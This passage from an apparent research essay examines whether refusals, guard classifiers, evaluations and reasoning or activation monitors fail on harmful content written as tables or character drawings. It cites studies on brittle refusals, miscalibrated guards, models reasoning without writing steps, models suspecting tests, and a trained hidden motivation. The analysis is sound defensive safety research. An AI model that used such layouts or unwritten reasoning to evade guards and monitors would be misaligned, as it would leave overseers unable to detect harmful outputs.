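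| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language model, office software | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Language model, office software | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

In the office tasks, a small Llama model imitated GPT-5.2 at jobs such as creating customer records. In one version, GPT-5.2 also followed safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address. On new tasks, the imitation error rose by 57 per cent when GPT-5.2 followed these rules and by 7 per cent when it did not. This error does not measure how often the small model acted unsafely, and the experiments changed the task, not the text format. The results still support the general point that an agent can extend an ability to new cases more easily than it can extend the safe use of that ability.

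Refusal may also generalize poorly because of the way models learn it. Zhang and colleagues compared two models' replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1 per cent of replies to harmless instructions and more than 20 per cent of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began with the same words. The researchers call such refusals an "outlier mode", a narrow pattern with little connection to the meaning of each request.

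To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or an explanation specific to the request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, so learning to refuse resembled memorizing an arbitrary string. The specific explanations were closer to what the model already tended to write. At the start of training, they produced a gradient (the signal that changes the weights) of size 7.3 in the output layer, compared with 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary string.

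The researchers then fine-tuned safety-trained models on 10,000 harmless instructions. Llama-3-8B's share of harmful replies rose from 41.9 to 79.8 per cent in the version trained on fixed refusals, and from 35.1 to 60.6 per cent in the version trained on specific explanations. For Mistral-7B, the shares rose from 23.9 to 86.5 per cent and from 10.5 to 70.1 per cent, respectively. Safety training that tied responses to the request's meaning thus held up somewhat better, but it also weakened.

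These results are less damaging for layout than the word "narrow" suggests, because the fixed refusal also appeared, almost word for word, in reply to harmful requests that were not in the training data. A model can therefore learn a narrow reply and still give it to a broad range of requests. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, which looks more directly at what triggers refusals, found that refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts, although sampling several replies and selecting the best showed that they had more safety knowledge than they normally used. A shortcut based on typical phrasing would be unlikely to trigger a refusal when the harmful meaning is in a drawing.

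### Evidence that safety training does carry over

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, found much broader transfer. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on simulated office work, such as completing jobs with a limited allowance of external requests. Exceeding the allowance was possible and earned more reward, because it allowed more work. One copy of the model received only the task reward, and another also lost a point for any violation:

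```
reward = task reward − 1   if the agent broke a rule at any time
reward = task reward       otherwise
```

A penalty of this kind makes obedience the best strategy only if it is larger than what the agent can gain by breaking the rule. The penalty worked well on the main task. Under a restricted allowance, the original model finished the job without a violation in 72.9 per cent of attempts, the copy trained only on task reward did so in 25.0 per cent, and the copy trained with the penalty did so in 91.7 per cent.

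The safer behaviour persisted when Shen replaced the names, documents and tools with those of another setting but kept the underlying task. It also persisted when the permission was worded differently, and when the limit applied to each account instead of to the total. In 32 new tasks where the rules for valid evidence changed during the work, the penalized copy completed 89.1 per cent of attempts safely, compared with 53.1 per cent for the other copy. When the same kind of task was set in warehouse work, financial settlement, manufacturing or public services, its advantage ranged from 12.5 to 50 percentage points.

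Some of these gaps overstate the benefit of safety training, because training on task reward alone had made the comparison model worse. The study also used only one small model, and it tested workflow rules rather than refusals of harmful requests. Still, it is good evidence that safety training can generalize beyond the exact form of its examples.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in a standard English wording and in four other versions, some partly or wholly in Chinese. The average refusal rate stayed between 75 and 82 per cent across the versions, and no version was the most dangerous for every model. But between 5 and 13 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, received a safe reply in the standard version and an unsafe one in at least one other.

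Chance does not explain these reversals. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the standard version five times on two of the models, no request changed from safe to unsafe. Harmless requests also changed from answered to refused at broadly similar rates, between 6 and 18 per cent. Refusal carried over well on average but unreliably for individual requests. An average for layout could hide the same problem. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

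Training a model to reason about safety may help its safety training carry over more broadly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training models on written safety policies. The developers put the relevant policy in the prompt, collected replies whose reasoning referred to it, and trained on those replies with the policy removed from the prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that followed the policy. OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike those in training.

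This approach could help with layout because a policy learned in prose can apply once the model has put the meaning of a table or drawing into prose. Written reasoning is not sufficient, since VisionReasoner-7B reasoned that it should refuse and complied anyway. But its developers trained it to locate objects, so it is weak evidence about models trained to act on their safety reasoning.

### New wording or new form

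The analogies support different conclusions partly because they involve different changes. Shen's agents faced new settings and phrasings but always acted through tools under rules stated in prose. Shayegani and colleagues changed the output from words to coordinates, and refusal did not carry over. Whether safety training carries over to layout depends largely on whether layout is more like a new wording or a new form.

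Layout resembles a new wording because the model receives the same vocabulary of tokens and usually answers in prose, but it also resembles a new form because the model has to recover the meaning by a different computation. Martorell's probes, for example, transferred poorly between descriptions and drawings of the same small grid. Whether safety training carries over may depend on the format. A Markdown table still contains the words themselves, so they could trigger a refusal learned from prose. In a large character drawing, there may be no token related to the subject.

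Researchers could use harmless content to test whether refusals learned from prose carry over to tables. They could train a model on prose examples to decline questions about one fictional company, then ask it about tables in which only the row and column identify that company. Questions about companies the model may discuss would show whether it can read the tables. Researchers could then add tables to the training data to see whether refusal improves in both formats, as it did when Shayegani and colleagues added coordinates.

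## What filters, evaluations and interpretability tools can miss

In addition to relying on refusals, developers run classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs, test the model before release, monitor its written reasoning and, increasingly, inspect its activations. An unnoticed ability to read layout could weaken each of these safeguards in a different way.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Guards are usually much smaller than the models they protect, and smaller models tend to read layout worse. On ASCIIEval, the text-only Qwen2.5-7B did little better than guessing, while GPT-5 correctly named more than half of the drawings from text. A guard that gives its label immediately also can't count rows and columns in writing first. It could therefore classify prose accurately but miss unsafe content in a grid that the main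 model understands.

In the notation of the previous section, the main model reads and answers a share r(1 − q) of harmful layouts. If the guard flags a share g of those, then

```
harmful layouts answered and not flagged = r(1 − q)(1 − g)
```

With r = 0.8 and q = 0.5, this is 4 per cent if the guard flags 90 per cent of them and 36 per cent if it flags 10 per cent. We cannot tell from a guard's score on prose which figure is closer to the truth.

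The evidence on guards comes from other unfamiliar kinds of input. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters. Its F1 score (a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms) was between 65 and 86 on standard tests with prompts and replies, but only 9.8 on ATBench, which consists of logs of AI agents using tools. A version with 4 billion parameters scored 8.3 on ATBench, and GPT-5.2 scored 66.5. The small guards failed even though the logs are ordinary text, with no rows and columns to reconstruct. However, judging an agent's actions is also a different task from judging a request.

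The researchers then rewrote 1,000 safety cases as user prompts, assistant replies, conversations, and logs of one or several agents. They fine-tuned the small guard to classify these examples, to give similar vectors to different versions of the same case, and to report realistic confidence. Its average F1 on three tests with unfamiliar inputs rose from 23.6 to 68.7, while its scores on the standard tests barely changed. Training only to classify the examples gave an average of 55.7, so most of the gain came from classification training.

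Pham and colleagues removed the kinds of input one at a time to find out which ones mattered. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a guard can take a policy stated in the prompt and apply it to agent logs. DynaBench tests the same ability on other interactions.

| Removed from training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| User prompts | 66.2 | 64.7 | 74.7 |
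| Assistant replies | 66.0 | 64.5 | 74.8 |
| Conversations | 66.3 | 64.4 | 74.8 |
| Single-agent logs | 62.4 | 60.5 | 73.8 |
| Multi-agent logs | 63.1 | 63.2 | 73.8 |

Only the agent logs made much difference. They were also the inputs most like two of the three tests, and single-agent logs made up 47 per cent of the training examples, so removing them nearly halved the data. The experiment suggests that a guard benefits from training on inputs similar to those it will receive. The experiment included no tables or drawings. A guard can learn to match a drawing with its prose version only if it can extract some meaning from the drawing.

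A guard's confidence also matters, because many systems send only uncertain cases to a person or a larger model. Every public guard that Pham and colleagues tested was badly miscalibrated on at least one of the three tests, where its confidence and accuracy differed by more than 30 points on average. If a guard can't read a grid but confidently labels it harmless, the system won't send it for review. Checking replies as well offers some protection, since the main model may answer a question about a grid in plain prose, which the guard can read.

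### What a fair evaluation would vary

When a model fails a test of reading grids, the failure may be specific to the test's format or settings, so its developer could be wrong to conclude that layout needs no safety testing. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning step by step, solved far more mazes when they were written as lists than when they were drawn as grids. Settings can matter too, as written reasoning more than doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for drawing networks.

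A fair test would therefore present the same content in several formats and sizes, with and without written reasoning. A prose version would serve as a control, showing whether the model can do the task at all. Size matters because a model may read a 5×5 grid perfectly but lose its place in a 50×50 one. Testing without written reasoning would show what the model can work out internally, which a monitor of its written reasoning would miss.

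The number of trials matters as well, particularly when a model never succeeds. After n independent failures, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

```
upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

If every trial fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26 per cent after 10 trials, 6 per cent after 50 and 1 per cent after 300. *Stuck in the Matrix* ran each setting ten times, so a zero in a single setting would not rule out an ability that works occasionally.

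Averaging scores over formats would hide the highest and lowest ones, which matter most. The important score for an ability is the highest in any format, because users may find that format even if the developer did not. For a safeguard, the important score is the lowest among the formats the model can read. Choosing the highest or lowest of many scores also selects for good or bad luck, so the evaluator should retest the chosen format with new items.

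### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends such monitoring alongside other methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

A filter that reads only a model's written output may miss how the model reads layout. Claude 3.5 Haiku has an estimate of the character count after layer 1, long before it produces its next token. A model could likewise find a table cell in its middle layers and write only the value, or recognize a drawing without explaining how.

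A monitor needs the meaning that the model recovered, not the column numbers. If the model restates a drawing or table in prose, the monitor can easily check it. The monitor can miss the meaning when the model acts on it without restating it, which seems most likely with short or familiar layouts. Models have often needed written steps for large grids and long routes, so their reasoning should reveal more in those cases.

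This protection may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One of their tests required models to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

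*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Neither result concerns layout, but a model that can do more mathematics internally can plausibly also do more of the counting and searching that grids require. Tests on grids without written reasoning would show whether it does.

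### Looking inside the model

Researchers can inspect activations without the model writing anything down, but to use probes they have to decide what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately started with probes and patching to test whether features, which need no such choice, were useful, and they made a poor start. They also warn that their geometric analysis takes researchers a lot of time and suits known quantities, such as a character count, better than complex ones that are hard to define. Probes and geometric analysis are therefore poorly suited to finding an ability that nobody has noticed, and automatic feature labels can miss it too, as they did with character counting.

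Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need neither a chosen quantity nor labelled features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation, training minimizes the average of

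```
‖h − ĥ‖²
```

The finished tools recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Their descriptions can reveal suspicions that a model does not write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. A harmful request in an odd layout might also look like a test to the model, and a refusal would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

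In another experiment, developers trained a hidden motivation into a Claude model. An automated investigator identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3 per cent without them. NLAs thus help to find things that nobody has specified in advance, although even with them the investigator failed in most attempts.

NLAs may describe a layout's subject better than its rows and columns, for three reasons. They read one middle-to-late layer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its character count in the first few layers. Their training began with summaries of the preceding text, and a summary would seldom mention that a token is in column 42. And if the column accounts for little of the variance in an activation, leaving it out of the description barely worsens the reconstruction.

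False details are a further problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were often right about the theme of a text but wrong about specifics, such as which king of a dynasty it mentions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces this to the training objective, which does not penalise a false claim if the rebuilt activation is equally accurate. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor model chose the true account of an activation over accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true account with one to four false claims, it chose correctly only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A wrong row or column in an otherwise accurate description would be this kind of error.

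Newer versions address some of these weaknesses. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) changed the training objective so that descriptions remained useful but accumulated fewer unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) combined activations from several layers and positions, which should suit layout better because layout information is spread over many tokens. They also found that long training can worsen results on some auditing tests, so improving reconstruction does not guarantee more reliable monitoring.

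The computation these tools require also limits their use. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every position in a 1,000-token table would take 300,000 tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to do this for every token of a long transcript. Lindsey still thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

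### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to train both the main model and its guard on safety examples in many formats. Both should then catch harmful content in the formats they were trained on, and probably in close variants, as UniGuard did after training on agent logs. Software can easily convert existing examples into tables, but good character drawings are harder to produce in quantity. The training also needs harmless examples in the same formats. When Shayegani and colleagues trained a model on safety examples with only coordinate answers, it refused more than twice as many harmless requests as when the examples also included answers in words. It is unclear whether this training would help with formats that nobody thought to include.

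Another option is to convert the text before checking it. A parser can rewrite each table cell next to its row and column headings, so that even a small guard doesn't have to match positions. For drawings, software can render the text in a fixed-width font and pass the picture to a guard that accepts images. GPT-5 recognized far more of the ASCIIEval drawings from images than from text, so a guard that receives the picture may recognize more than the main model. This helps safety, but the guard can also block content that the main model could not have read.

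Converting the text before a guard checks it adds a processing step and, for pictures, requires a guard with good vision. Parsers work only on formats whose rules they implement, and rendering helps only if the image model recognizes the result. Claude Opus 4 misnamed most of the same drawings even when it received them as images. The guard should also check the original text, since conversion can lose information. None of the ASCIIEval results measure how well a guard detects harm, so developers would have to test this separately.

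An internal monitor would examine the main model's activations, so it would not need to be able to read the layout itself. A linear probe for harmful content takes little compute, only one dot product per activation it checks, and could in principle catch a harmful meaning in any format. However, it requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators often lack, and it works only if the model represents the meaning of a layout much as it represents the same meaning in prose. There is reason to doubt this because Martorell's position probes transferred poorly between formats, though the subject of a text may transfer better than a location in a grid. Researchers could check this with harmless subjects by training a probe on prose about animals and testing it on tables and drawings of them.

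False alarms limit all these remedies, because harmful layouts are probably rare. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 contains one, and a monitor catches every case but also flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. A second check on the flagged messages, such as rendering them, would be practical at that rate, but it could not catch any harmful layouts that the first monitor missed.
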